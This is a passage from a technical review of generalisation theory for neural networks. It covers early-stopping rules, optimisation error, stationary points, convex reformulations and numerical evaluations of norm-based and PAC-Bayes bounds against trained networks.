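Stopping gradient descent early also regularises, because a network that starts at zero fits little of the noise in the first few steps. The number of steps then replaces $\lambda$ as the tuning parameter. The discrepancy principle stops training when the mean squared residual has fallen to the noise variance $\sigma^2$, because the residuals of $g^*$ are exactly the noise.

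The mean squared noise differs from $\sigma^2$ by an amount of order $\sigma^2/\sqrt n$, so the plain discrepancy principle is too imprecise for fast rates. Nguyen and Mücke (2026), in *A Smoothed Discrepancy Principle for Random Feature Methods and Neural Networks*, build on earlier work that smooths the residuals. Smoothing damps the directions in which the data carry little signal, and the rule then compares the smoothed residuals with their expected size under pure noise. Using a single degree of smoothing can stop training too early, so they require the stopping condition to hold at many degrees at once.

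Their theorems cover random-feature methods, which train only the last layer, and networks with one hidden layer in the neural tangent kernel regime. In that regime the network is so wide that its weights barely move, and it behaves like a linear model with fixed features. The squared error at new inputs then falls at the best possible rate for the smoothness of $g^*$, and the rule does not take that smoothness as an input. The conditions for networks are:

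- a known noise variance, or a consistent estimate of it, and sub-Gaussian noise;
- a target in the function space of the kernel;
- an activation with bounded first and second derivatives, which excludes ReLU;
- starting weights for which the network's output is zero.

Nguyen and Mücke describe the rule as fully data-driven, but it contains two constants that, in the theorems, depend on the unknown smoothness. They conjecture that both can equal 1 for random features, but this would fail for networks. The rule also selects the width from values up to about $n$, and the width must be at least a constant times $(\log n)^8$. With that constant equal to 1, no width on the list qualifies at realistic sample sizes, because $(\log n)^8$ exceeds $n$ until $n$ reaches about 200 billion. The experiments use kernel and random-feature methods, so they don't test the rule on trained networks.

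### What an imperfect fit costs

Now take $\lambda$ as given and suppose that training ends at a network $\hat g$ with scale $\hat\kappa$ that is not a global minimiser. We saw that a shortfall in the fit simply adds to the oracle inequality. If the penalised criterion of $\hat g$ exceeds that of a competitor $\kappa g_\Omega$ by $\varepsilon$, then

$$\mathrm{err}(\hat g)\le\mathrm{err}(\kappa g_\Omega)+2\lambda\kappa+\varepsilon .$$

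More data do not shrink the optimisation error. In the risk bounds of *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, this error likewise appears once in the slow-rate version and twice in the fast-rate version.

The gap $\varepsilon$ is relative to the competitor, so it can be zero or negative without a global minimum. If the competitor equals $g^*$ at the observed inputs and has scale $\kappa_*$, its criterion is $\frac1n\sum_iu_i^2+\lambda\kappa_*$. Substituting this gives

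$$\mathrm{err}(\hat g)\le\lambda\kappa_*+\Big(\text{criterion of }\hat g-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nu_i^2\Big) .$$

With 10,000 observations and standard normal noise, the mean squared noise is usually within 0.03 of 1. If training brings the criterion down to 1.05, the prediction error is therefore at most about $\lambda\kappa_*+0.08$. Training only has to bring the criterion close to the noise variance, which an analyst can check if they know that variance.

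A second check does not require the noise variance. *A Convex Relaxation Approach to Generalization Analysis for Parallel Positively Homogeneous Networks* (2024) uses an identity that holds at stationary points, where the gradient of the criterion is zero. For the scale form, setting the derivative with respect to $\kappa$ to zero gives

$$\frac2n\sum_{i=1}^n r_i\,\hat g(x_i)=\lambda\hat\kappa,\qquad r_i=y_i-\hat g(x_i) .$$

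The squared loss is convex in the predictions, so $(y_i-\kappa g_\Omega(x_i))^2\ge r_i^2-2r_i\big(\kappa g_\Omega(x_i)-\hat g(x_i)\big)$. Averaging over the data and inserting the identity shows that

$$\varepsilon\le\kappa\,(S-\lambda),\qquad S=\sup_{h(\Omega)\le1}\left|\frac2n\sum_{i=1}^n r_i\,g_\Omega(x_i)\right| .$$

If $S\le\lambda$, the trained network is a global minimiser, whatever its depth. But $S$ is the effective noise computed with the residuals instead of the noise, so certifying the training requires solving the same hard maximisation problem as calibrating $\lambda$.

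### Guarantees at stationary points

Lederer's estimator penalises only the last matrix, and its criterion is convex in that matrix. At a stationary point, the last matrix is therefore the best one for the trained hidden layers. The proof of the oracle inequality still works if the competitors share those hidden layers:

$$\mathrm{err}(\hat g)\le\inf_{W}\big\{\mathrm{err}(g_W)+2\lambda\|W\|_1\big\} ,$$

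where $g_W$ has the trained hidden layers and last matrix $W$. Choosing $W=0$ shows that a stationary point is never worse than always predicting zero, provided that $\lambda$ exceeds the effective noise. To do better, some reweighting of the trained hidden units has to come close to $g^*$.

Without a penalty, very wide networks are easy to train to zero squared error. Suppose the last hidden layer has at least $n$ units and their outputs at the $n$ inputs span all possible response vectors. Then the last matrix alone can reproduce any responses, so every stationary point where this spanning condition holds has a squared error of zero. *Mean Field Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion for networks of infinite width, assuming that training converges. When the responses are noisy, zero squared error is the wrong goal, because a network that achieves it has fitted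 all the noise.

Other results connect stationary points directly to the risk. *Stationary Points of a Shallow Neural Network with Quadratic Activations* covers networks whose hidden units square their inputs, when a network of the same kind generates the responses. If the weight matrix has full rank, every approximately stationary point is close to optimal both on the data and for new inputs. *Understanding Generalization and Optimization Performance of Deep CNNs* (2018) pairs the stationary points of the average loss with those of the expected loss. The distance between paired points is of order $1/\sqrt n$, up to a logarithmic factor, but the result holds only if the points are non-degenerate and hence isolated. Without a penalty, ReLU networks usually fail this condition, because rescaling a hidden unit moves the weights along a curve of equal loss.

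Taheri, Xie and Lederer (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Approximate Stationary Points of Shallow Neural Networks*, study shallow linear networks fitted with a penalty. They prove guarantees at stationary points and at points nearby, and these guarantees match those for global minimisers up to logarithmic factors. Any such guarantee has to exclude the network with all weights zero, which is stationary for every data set because the gradient for each layer contains the other layer as a factor.

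Their extension to shallow ReLU networks assumes nearly identical first-layer weight matrices. This is a strong assumption because finding a good first layer is the hard part of training; once that layer is fixed, the remaining problem is a lasso. They describe the theory as limited to shallow networks for now.

Even checking whether a ReLU network is near a stationary point can be difficult, because many linear pieces of the loss may meet at one point. *Testing Approximate Stationarity Concepts for Piecewise Affine Functions* (2025) formulates this check as a decision problem for convolutional networks.

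### Convex reformulations

For some networks, we can replace the training problem with a convex one that has the same minimum. In *A Library of Mirrors*, Zeger, Wang and colleagues do this for data with a single input variable and networks made of parallel chains, with shifts and one ReLU unit per layer. The penalty is the sum of the $(L+1)$-th powers of the absolute weights. Balancing the weights in a chain, as in the comparison of sums and products of norms, turns this into a penalty on the absolute value of their product. Training is then equivalent to a lasso whose columns are a fixed list of functions evaluated at the data.

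| Hidden layers | New functions in the list | Length of the list | At $n$ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ramps that start at a data point | $2n$ | 2,000 |
| 2 | Ramps that level off at another data point | $4n^2$ | 4 million |
| 3 | Ramps with a kink at the mirror image of one data point in another | $16n^3$ | 16 billion |

This closes both gaps for a network with one input and one hidden layer. A lasso solver finds the global minimum, and the effective noise is a maximum over $2n$ known columns, after an adjustment for the unpenalised intercept. The approach becomes computationally demanding with more layers, and Zeger and colleagues describe training standard deep networks as challenging.

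Mert Pilanci and Tolga Ergen had earlier found a convex form for networks with several inputs and one hidden layer, but its size grows with the number of activation patterns, the same rapid growth as in the simulation above. *Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time* (2024) simplifies the problem and solves it in polynomial time, to within a logarithmic factor of the minimum. Under an additional assumption, gradient methods with random starting weights reach stationary points of similar quality.

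Training to within a multiplicative factor of the criterion's minimum is not enough for the oracle inequality, because the minimum usually includes most of the noise variance. If the minimum is 1.1 and training reaches twice that, the gap is $\varepsilon=1.1$. For a target with mean square 1, this gap is larger than the error from predicting zero, and more data do not reduce it.

### Following gradient descent to a risk bound

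Some analyses specify the training algorithm completely and bound the error of the network it produces. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* does this for a weighted sum of many small ReLU networks in parallel. The hidden weights start at random values and the output weights start at zero. After each gradient step, a projection keeps the hidden weights within distance 1 of their starting values and limits the sum of the absolute values of the output weights.

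The argument follows the oracle inequality for shared hidden layers:

1. An approximation theorem supplies a modest number of target sub-networks whose weighted sum is close to $g^*$.
2. With enough random starts, some sub-networks begin close to each target. Spreading a target's output weight over several copies keeps each weight small.
3. The squared error is convex in the output weights, so gradient descent does nearly as well as this comparison network.

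The second step determines how wide the network must be. If a sub-network has ten weights and each must start within an interval covering 1 per cent of its range, a random draw succeeds with probability $10^{-20}$. In this proof, training mainly selects sub-networks whose random starting weights are already good, and does not have to improve them.

Kohler, Krzyżak and Römer (2026), in *Learning of deep neural network regression estimates using gradient descent with pruning*, analyse a single network with logistic activations. Before training, each unit beyond the first hidden layer keeps only $r$ randomly chosen incoming connections. Gradient descent then runs without projections, using step sizes that adapt to the data, and stops once the step sizes add up to 1.

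The table compares the two theorems for a $\beta$-smooth target, where $c$ is an unspecified constant. The examples use one input, $\beta=1$, $n=100$ and $c=1$.

| | Parallel ReLU networks | Pruned logistic network |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Of order $\log n$ | At least $\log_2(\beta+d)$ |
| Connections kept per unit | All within a sub-network | $r\ge4(\beta+d)^2$ |
| Width required | More than $n^{c(\log n+1)}$ sub-networks | More than $n^{8Lr^{L-1}(d+1)+10}$ units per layer |
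| Example | $10^{11}$ sub-networks | $10^{52}$ units for $L=1$, $10^{1044}$ for $L=2$ |
| Gradient steps | (Number of sub-networks)$^2\,n^2$ | At most a power of $n$ |
| Example | $10^{26}$ | Up to $10^{82}$ for $L=1$ |
| Squared error, up to logarithms | $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$ | $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$ |

The second rate is the best possible. If the inputs lie close enough to a surface of dimension $d^*<d$, then $d^*$ replaces $d$ in the exponent. But the logarithmic factor is $(\log n)^{4dL+3}$, which is about 44,000 in the example with one hidden layer, so the bound is vacuous there even if we set its constant to 1.

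Kohler and colleagues also tested the method on simulated data with one input and 100 to 400 observations. Their networks had four hidden layers of 2,000 units with eight connections per unit, far from the widths in the theorem. They chose the stopping time and the range of the starting weights on held-out data. With 100 observations and the higher noise level, their networks had a median squared error of 0.0086, compared with 0.0136 for an ordinary network with three hidden layers and 0.0076 for a smoothing spline, a standard method for one input. The spline had the lowest median of the three in all six settings.

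Networks of practical size can thus do well, but the theorems do not explain why. In a similar experiment in the review, 512 parallel networks with four units per hidden layer were trained for 40,000 steps without projections and solved a noise-free differential equation to within 0.11 per cent. The review's projected-descent theorems do not cover ordinary dense or convolutional networks trained in the usual way.

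### Implicit regularisation from small starting weights

Even without a penalty, gradient descent can favour solutions with a small entry-sum norm. The clearest theory again concerns diagonal linear networks, now with any number of layers. They represent each regression coefficient as

$$\beta_j=a_j^D-b_j^D ,$$

where $D=L+1$ is the number of layers of weights. All the $a_j$ and $b_j$ start at the same small value $\alpha^{1/D}$, so every coefficient starts at zero. For $D\ge2$, a weight's speed is proportional to its size raised to the power $D-1$. Coefficients that the data support strongly grow first, while the others stay close to zero.

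Suppose there are more coefficients than observations, so that many coefficient vectors fit the responses exactly. As $\alpha$ goes to zero, the limit of training approaches the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients. For gradient descent with infinitely small steps, Matt and Stöger (2025) proved in *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks* that the distance between this limit and that fit is of order $\alpha^{1-\varrho}$ for $D=2$ and of order $\alpha$ for $D\ge3$. Their upper and lower bounds have the same dependence on $\alpha$. The number $\varrho<1$ depends on the data and is close to 1 if moving to some other exact fit barely increases the sum of absolute coefficients.

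For example, take a single observation that requires $\beta_1+0.9\beta_2=1$. The exact fit with the smallest sum is $(1,0)$, and $\varrho=0.9$. If $\alpha=10^{-10}$, training with $D=2$ ends at $\beta_2\approx0.09$, whereas $D=3$ ends at about $10^{-7}$. For small $\alpha$ and $D\ge3$, $\beta_2$ is about

$$\alpha\left(\frac{1}{(1-\varrho)^{D/(D-2)}}-\frac{1}{(1+\varrho)^{D/(D-2)}}\right) ,$$

which is $1000\alpha$ for $D=3$ and $19\alpha$ for $D=9$. Additional layers therefore continue to help, in this example.

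Matt and Stöger found the same pattern in simulations with 60 observations and 300 coefficients, five of them nonzero. They used an equivalent algorithm to compute the limits to which training converges. Noise pushed $\varrho$ close to 1, and networks with $D=2$ estimated the true coefficients less accurately than exact $\ell_1$ minimisation, even with $\alpha=10^{-7}$. Deeper networks were as accurate as exact minimisation, even with larger starting weights.

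This kind of regularisation does not replace $\lambda$ in the prediction-error bound. The limit fits every response exactly, so its prediction error at the observed inputs is the mean squared noise, regardless of the depth or how small $\alpha$ is. It corresponds to a lasso with $\lambda$ shrunk to zero, far below the effective noise. To lower the prediction error, we would have to stop training before the fit is exact, but the bounds of Matt and Stöger do not cover early stopping.

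## Putting numbers into a bound and testing it on trained networks

If the tuning parameter is right and training reaches the global minimum, the guarantee is twice the tuning parameter times the norm of the target. Whether the guarantee is useful depends on its numerical value. For the running example with a million observations, two published guarantees come to about 8,900 and 0.78.

### The running example with a million observations

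Let the target be a network of the same shape as the one we fit, with norm product 1, and let every input have Euclidean length 1. The bounds of Taheri and colleagues and of Lederer each contain a constant that depends on the noise, and neither paper states its value. We set both constants to 1, an assumption that neither paper supports.

Taheri and colleagues limit the total norm of all layers. Their bound is $2\lambda\kappa$, which we can build up factor by factor:

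| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $(2/L)^L$ | $0.2^{10}$ | $1.02\times10^{-7}$ |
| $\sqrt{L\log(2P)}$ | $\sqrt{10\times10.92}$ | 10.4 |
| $\log(2n)/\sqrt n$ | $14.5/1{,}000$ | 0.0145 |
| $\lambda$ | Product of the three values above | $1.55\times10^{-8}$ |
| $\kappa$ | $11^{11}$ | $2.85\times10^{11}$ |
| $2\lambda\kappa$ | | 8,860 |

The tuning parameter is tiny, but $\kappa$ has to undo the normalisation. The output of a network with norm product 1 never exceeds the largest input coordinate, so always predicting zero gives a squared error of at most 1. The bound is almost 9,000 times that, and it falls below 1 only at about $4.4\times10^{14}$ observations.

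Lederer limits each inner layer separately, so the last layer has norm 1. His bound uses the largest input coordinate, which is also at most 1 here. It comes to

$$2\sqrt{\frac{L\big(\log(2nP)\big)^3}{n}}=2\sqrt{\frac{10\times24.73^3}{10^6}}=2\sqrt{0.151}\approx0.78 .$$

Two variants from earlier help to show where the difference comes from. The first is the bound of Taheri and colleagues with the straight-line argument, which removes the powers of 2. The second is the threshold from peeling inside an exponential, which has no unknown constants. For the second, we assume symmetric noise with $\sigma=1$ and a failure probability of 5 per cent.

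| Bound | Value at $n=10^6$ | Falls below 1 at about |
|---|---|---|
| Taheri and colleagues | 8,860 | $4.4\times10^{14}$ observations |
| The same with the straight-line argument | 8.7 | 130 million |
| Lederer | 0.78 | 560,000 |
| Peeling inside an exponential | 0.022 | 490 |

All four rows concern the same target and equivalent estimators. The values range from 8,860 to 0.022 because the proofs and assumed constants differ, not because of how hard the target is to learn.

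In the proof by Taheri and colleagues, the constant $a$ is 40 times another constant, which they take to be at least $\gamma/8$. Their noise condition implies that $\gamma$ is at least the standard deviation of the noise, so if the standard deviation is 1, $a$ is at least 5 and the bound is at least 44,000. Lederer's bound is more sensitive to the assumption about the constants, because a constant of 1.3 would already push it above 1.

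Even 0.78 is not clearly useful, because always predicting the average response gives an expected error of at most about 0.25. By the inequality from the discussion of depth, a target with ten hidden layers and norm product 1 can hardly take both signs, so its values lie almost entirely within an interval of length 1 and their variance is at most about 0.25. Lederer's bound falls below 0.25 only with 13 million observations, and the peeling bound only with about 7,800.

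The norm product of 1 is also a strong assumption. The function $g^*(x)=x_1$ has a norm product of 2,048 at this depth. Its peeling bound is 45 at a million observations and falls below 1 only at about two billion. With a million observations, ordinary least squares on the 100 inputs has an error of about 0.0001. Penalising the product of the row-sum norms would help, because that product is only 2 for this function, which lowers the peeling bound at a million observations to 0.044.

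### Five checks for a published bound

The same questions arise for almost any bound of this kind.

1. What stays fixed as the network grows? The bound of Taheri and colleagues, for example, decreases with depth if $\kappa$ is fixed, but not if the norm product is. For width, the thing to look for is whether the norm can stay the same in a wider network.
2. Whose norm does the bound contain? An oracle inequality contains the norm of the target or of a comparison network, which nobody can measure on real data. Many bounds in machine learning contain the norm of the fitted network, which anyone can compute after training. The type of norm matters as well, as the change from 2,048 to 2 shows.
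3. Do the constants have values? *Bound to Disagree* (2026) lists unknown universal constants among the reasons why many norm-based bounds cannot be computed at all. Such a bound can still give a rate, but it cannot certify a network.
4. What does "$n$ large enough" mean? In the theorem of Taheri and colleagues it is harmless, since about a hundred observations suffice for standard normal noise. For the early-stopping rule of Nguyen and Mücke, it meant about 200 billion even with the constant set to 1.
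5. How well does a trivial predictor do? For regression we can compare with zero, with the average response, and with a linear fit. For a classification error rate, any bound above 1 is vacuous, and with ten equally common classes, guessing at random already gives 0.9.

### How large the norms of trained networks are

The calculations above assumed a value for the norm. Other researchers have measured norms in networks trained for practical tasks, mostly image classifiers. The target's norm is unknown in such tasks, so these researchers evaluate bounds that use the trained network's norm instead.

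*A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2023) used the path norm, which is the sum, over all paths from an input to an output, of the absolute value of the product of the weights along the path. In the small two-layer network from earlier, the four paths contribute 3, 1, 2 and 2, so the path norm is 8, while the norm product is 16. In a fully connected network with one output, the path norm is never larger than the norm product, so a norm-based bound has its best chance of being small when it uses the path norm.

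Gonon and colleagues extended the definition and the peeling proof to networks with shifts, pooling and skip connections (links that bypass layers). This let them evaluate a bound on ResNets, a standard family of image classifiers, trained on 1.27 million ImageNet photographs. The smallest, ResNet18, has a path norm of $1.3\times10^{30}$. For the cross-entropy loss, their bound on the gap between test and training loss is about 0.12 times the path norm. This gives about $10^{29}$ for ResNet18, whereas the actual gap is of order 1. The bound would be informative only for a path norm below about 10. For the four deeper ResNets, the path norm was too large for 32-bit arithmetic, whose limit is about $3\times10^{38}$.

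These numbers are so large because the path norm ignores cancellation. We can see this in the running example before any training. Draw the weights with the usual standard deviation, $\sqrt{2/w}$ for $w$ incoming units, and let every input coordinate be 1 or $-1$. The output then has a root-mean-square size of 1.4. The expected path norm is

$$11.3\times7.98^{10}\approx1.2\times10^{10} ,$$

where 11.3 and 7.98 are the average sums of absolute weights entering one unit, in the first layer and in the later ones. Positive and negative paths almost cancel in the output, but in the path norm they add up.

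Gonon and colleagues reduced the path norm of ResNet18 by repeatedly deleting its smallest weights and retraining. After 19 rounds the norm had fallen from about $10^{30}$ to about $10^{17}$. For the first 11 rounds the pruned network was also more accurate on test images than the full one. So accurate networks with much smaller norms exist, although the bound remains vacuous by many orders of magnitude. Gonon and colleagues did not penalise the path norm in these experiments, and they leave open whether doing so could produce an accurate network with an informative bound.

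They also computed a version of the path norm that squares the products before adding them. It is about 250 for ResNet18 and 110 for ResNet34, but rises to $2\times10^8$ for ResNet50 and $9\times10^{10}$ for ResNet152. Their theorem does not cover this version, so the small values do not yet give a guarantee.

### Norms that grow with the sample

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that the bounds were far too large and also did not fall at the same rate as the error when data were added. If the rates had matched, better constants might eventually have made the bounds small enough.

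They trained fully connected ReLU networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on MNIST samples of different sizes $n$, using stochastic gradient descent with one image per step. They stopped each run once the network classified 99 per cent of its training images correctly by a fixed margin, which makes networks trained on different sample sizes comparable. The test error fell like $n^{-0.43}$, close to the slow rate. The product of the layers' operator norms grew roughly in proportion to $n$, and the distance of the weights from their starting values grew at least like $n^{0.4}$.

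These norms are in the numerator of the bounds, and their growth more than cancels the factor $1/\sqrt n$. Two prominent bounds grew at least like $n^{0.68}$. With ten times as much data, the test error fell by a factor of 2.7, while the bounds rose by a factor of 4.8. A bound based on the number of parameters at least shrinks as $n$ grows. Nagarajan and Kolter quote one of order depth times width over $\sqrt n$, which for this network is about 21 at 60,000 images with the constant set to 1.

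The result depends on the training method. The bounds improved when each training step used more images. Gonon and colleagues also varied the number of training images and saw no clear trend in the path norm, which changed more with the number of passes through the data.

Nagarajan and Kolter trained their networks without an explicit penalty, which limits what the experiment implies for penalised least squares. For a target that is itself a network, doubling the tuning parameter keeps the fitted scale within three times the target's, so the fitted scale cannot keep growing with $n$. Nagarajan and Kolter also acknowledge that their results do not rule out such bounds working for training with explicit regularisation.

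They also proved a negative result about uniform convergence bounds, which control the largest difference between average and expected loss over a class of functions. They constructed classification problems, one of them with a linear classifier, in which gradient descent reaches a test error of at most $\varepsilon$ but every two-sided uniform convergence bound is at least $1-\varepsilon$. This holds even for the smallest possible class, which contains only classifiers that training produces and that have a small test error. The decision boundaries in these examples are simple on a large scale but have tiny irregularities that depend on the sample. This argument does not apply to the oracle inequality at the observed inputs, because that inequality compares two networks on the same data, but its extension to new inputs uses uniform convergence.

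### Ranking networks by their norms

Even a vacuous bound might correctly indicate which of two networks generalises better. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They used three values for each of seven settings, including depth, width, learning rate and weight decay. This gave 2,187 convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, all trained to nearly the same training loss. Repetitions and a second data set brought the total to more than 10,000.

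For each of about 40 measures they computed a rank correlation with the generalisation gap, the test error rate minus the training error rate. The correlation is 1 if the measure orders every pair of networks correctly and $-1$ if it orders every pair the wrong way round. The table gives the correlation over all networks and the average correlation when only depth or only width changes.

| Measure | All networks | Only depth changes | Only width changes |
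|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.909 | −0.171 |
| Bound with the product of operator norms | −0.537 | −0.908 | −0.240 |
| Distance from the starting weights | −0.263 | 0.526 | −0.166 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.934 | 0.178 |
| Sharpness | 0.484 | 0.824 | 0.269 |

Sharpness, which measures how easily small changes to the weights, scaled to each weight's size, damage the fit to the training data, did best. The bound based on operator norms ordered about 77 per cent of pairs wrongly, much worse than guessing.

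The path norm looks better, but partly because it tracks depth. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a measure based only on depth, and otherwise random, would score 0.362, almost the same as the path norm's 0.373. But when the score is computed for one setting at a time and averaged over all seven, such a measure would get 0.11 and the path norm gets 0.311, so the path norm does contain some information about the other settings.

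In the first row, deeper networks had the smaller gap in about 95 per cent of comparisons, and wider networks in about 59 per cent. Any bound based only on the number of parameters predicts that deeper and wider networks will have larger gaps.

Width had a similar effect in the differential-equation experiment from *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*. At width 512, the network had about 16 times as many parameters as the training objective had points. Between widths 16 and 512, the largest second derivative and similar measures of the fitted functions' roughness rose by only about 1 per cent. The norm product grew far less than the parameter count, but it still rose as the error fell.

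Newer norm-based bounds mostly have the same problem. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) describes norm-based bounds as "largely vacuous by large margins", and *Bound to Disagree* also calls them generally vacuous. *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2026) adds that most of them still contain a product of weight norms, which brings an implicit exponential dependence on depth.

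### Bounds that do fall below 1

Some recent bounds are small enough to be informative for an actual network with more weights than observations, because they use a quantity other than the full norm of the weights.

Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, subtract the random starting weights. For a network with one hidden layer and one output, they use

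$$\sum_j |v_j|\,\big\|w_j-w_j^{(0)}\big\|_2 ,$$

where $w_j$ holds the weights entering hidden unit $j$, $w_j^{(0)}$ holds their starting values, and $v_j$ is the weight leaving the unit. In their experiments this is much smaller than the ordinary path norm. That makes sense after the calculation for the running example, where random starting weights alone produced a path norm of $10^{10}$. The resulting bounds on the classification error were below 1 for networks with far more parameters than training examples, and a lower bound shows that their complexity estimate is tight up to a constant factor.

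Lei and Xie describe the dependence on width as logarithmic, but this is true only of the term with the path norm. Another term contains the outputs of all hidden units at the starting weights. If the output weights have a fixed Frobenius norm, that term grows like the square root of the width, unless the starting weights shrink as the network widens. The theory also covers only networks with one hidden layer.

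PAC-Bayes bounds take a different route. They concern a randomised network, whose weights come from a probability distribution $Q$ that may depend on the data. Before seeing the data, the analyst also fixes a reference distribution $R$. Apart from a small correction, with probability at least $1-\delta$ the average test error rate exceeds the average training error rate by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,R)+\log(1/\delta)}{2n}} ,$$

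where the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,R)$ measures how far $Q$ has moved from $R$. With 60,000 images and a divergence of 20,000, the gap is at most 0.41. Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy had already obtained non-vacuous bounds in this way in 2017, by optimising over $Q$.

Rescaling the layers can make the divergence in such a bound arbitrarily large without changing the function, and a penalty on the sum of all weights has the same weakness. Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, remove part of this arbitrariness by searching for the rescaling with the smallest divergence. They tested the method on fully connected networks for MNIST, with test accuracies between 96 and 98 per cent, and on a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 with 86 per cent. The divergence typically fell to a quarter of its original value. Because the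 bounds depend on its square root, they roughly halved, and some that had been vacuous dropped below 1. The guarantee applies to the randomised network, not the single network that training produced.

*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) explains that classical complexity measures for the weights of large language models remain too large to give useful bounds. It instead applies a bound to the choice of a prompt, where there are far fewer options. If $R$ gives equal probability to every 20-token prompt from a vocabulary of a million, the divergence is at most $20\log10^6\approx276$. The formula still gives 1.2 with 100 examples and 0.37 with 1,000, so a more informative $R$ is needed when there are few examples.

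A held-out test set is a simpler way to certify a single classifier. With 10,000 test images not used in training, the true error rate is at most 0.012 above the observed rate, with probability at least 95 per cent. A bound computed from the weights is interesting mainly for what it might explain, or for the guidance it gives before the data are collected.

### Which claims the theorems prove

It is easy to slide from one of the following claims to another, and only the first has a proof.

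The theorems show that penalised wide networks can predict well, even with more weights than observations. They require the target to be close to a network with a small norm, $\lambda$ to exceed the effective noise, and training to come close to the minimum of the criterion.

None of the theorems implies that more width or depth improves prediction. Extra units or layers can lower the bound by reducing the approximation error, but a lower upper bound does not prove a lower error. The support for this claim comes from experiments such as those of Jiang and colleagues, and it may not extend beyond the kinds of network and data they used.

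The bounds do not explain why large trained networks generalise, because the measured norms of these networks are far too large for the bounds to be informative. According to Nagarajan and Kolter, a bound that explains generalisation should be small, vary with width and depth as the error does, apply to the network that ordinary training produces, increase when some labels are random, and fall with more data as fast as the error does. The bounds for penalised least squares do increase with the noise, and they fall at a definite rate as data is added. But they apply to a different estimator from the one people usually train, and they do not reproduce the improvement observed in larger networks.

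The experiments above are strong evidence against the third claim, but they do not test the first, because none of them fitted the estimators of Taheri and colleagues or of Lederer. A direct test would simulate data from a network with a known norm product, fit the penalised estimator, and compare its prediction error with the bound.

### Fitting the noise without a penalty

Large networks can often fit their training data exactly and still predict new data well, even when the responses contain noise. Researchers call this benign overfitting. The theorems for penalised least squares do not cover it, because an exact fit to noisy responses requires a $\lambda$ far below the effective noise.

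The prediction error is also the wrong measure for this phenomenon, since it equals the mean squared noise for every exact fit, even one that is almost perfect at new inputs. Suppose a single input takes 10,000 evenly spaced values in $[0,1]$, and the fitted function equals $g^*$ except for a triangular spike at each value, one millionth wide and just high enough to reach the noisy response. For a new input drawn uniformly from $[0,1]$, the expected squared distance from $g^*$ is about $0.003\,\sigma^2$.

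This function's predictions are excellent, but a norm-based bound cannot show this. With noise of size 1, the spikes have slopes of about two million, and the norm product must be at least that large.
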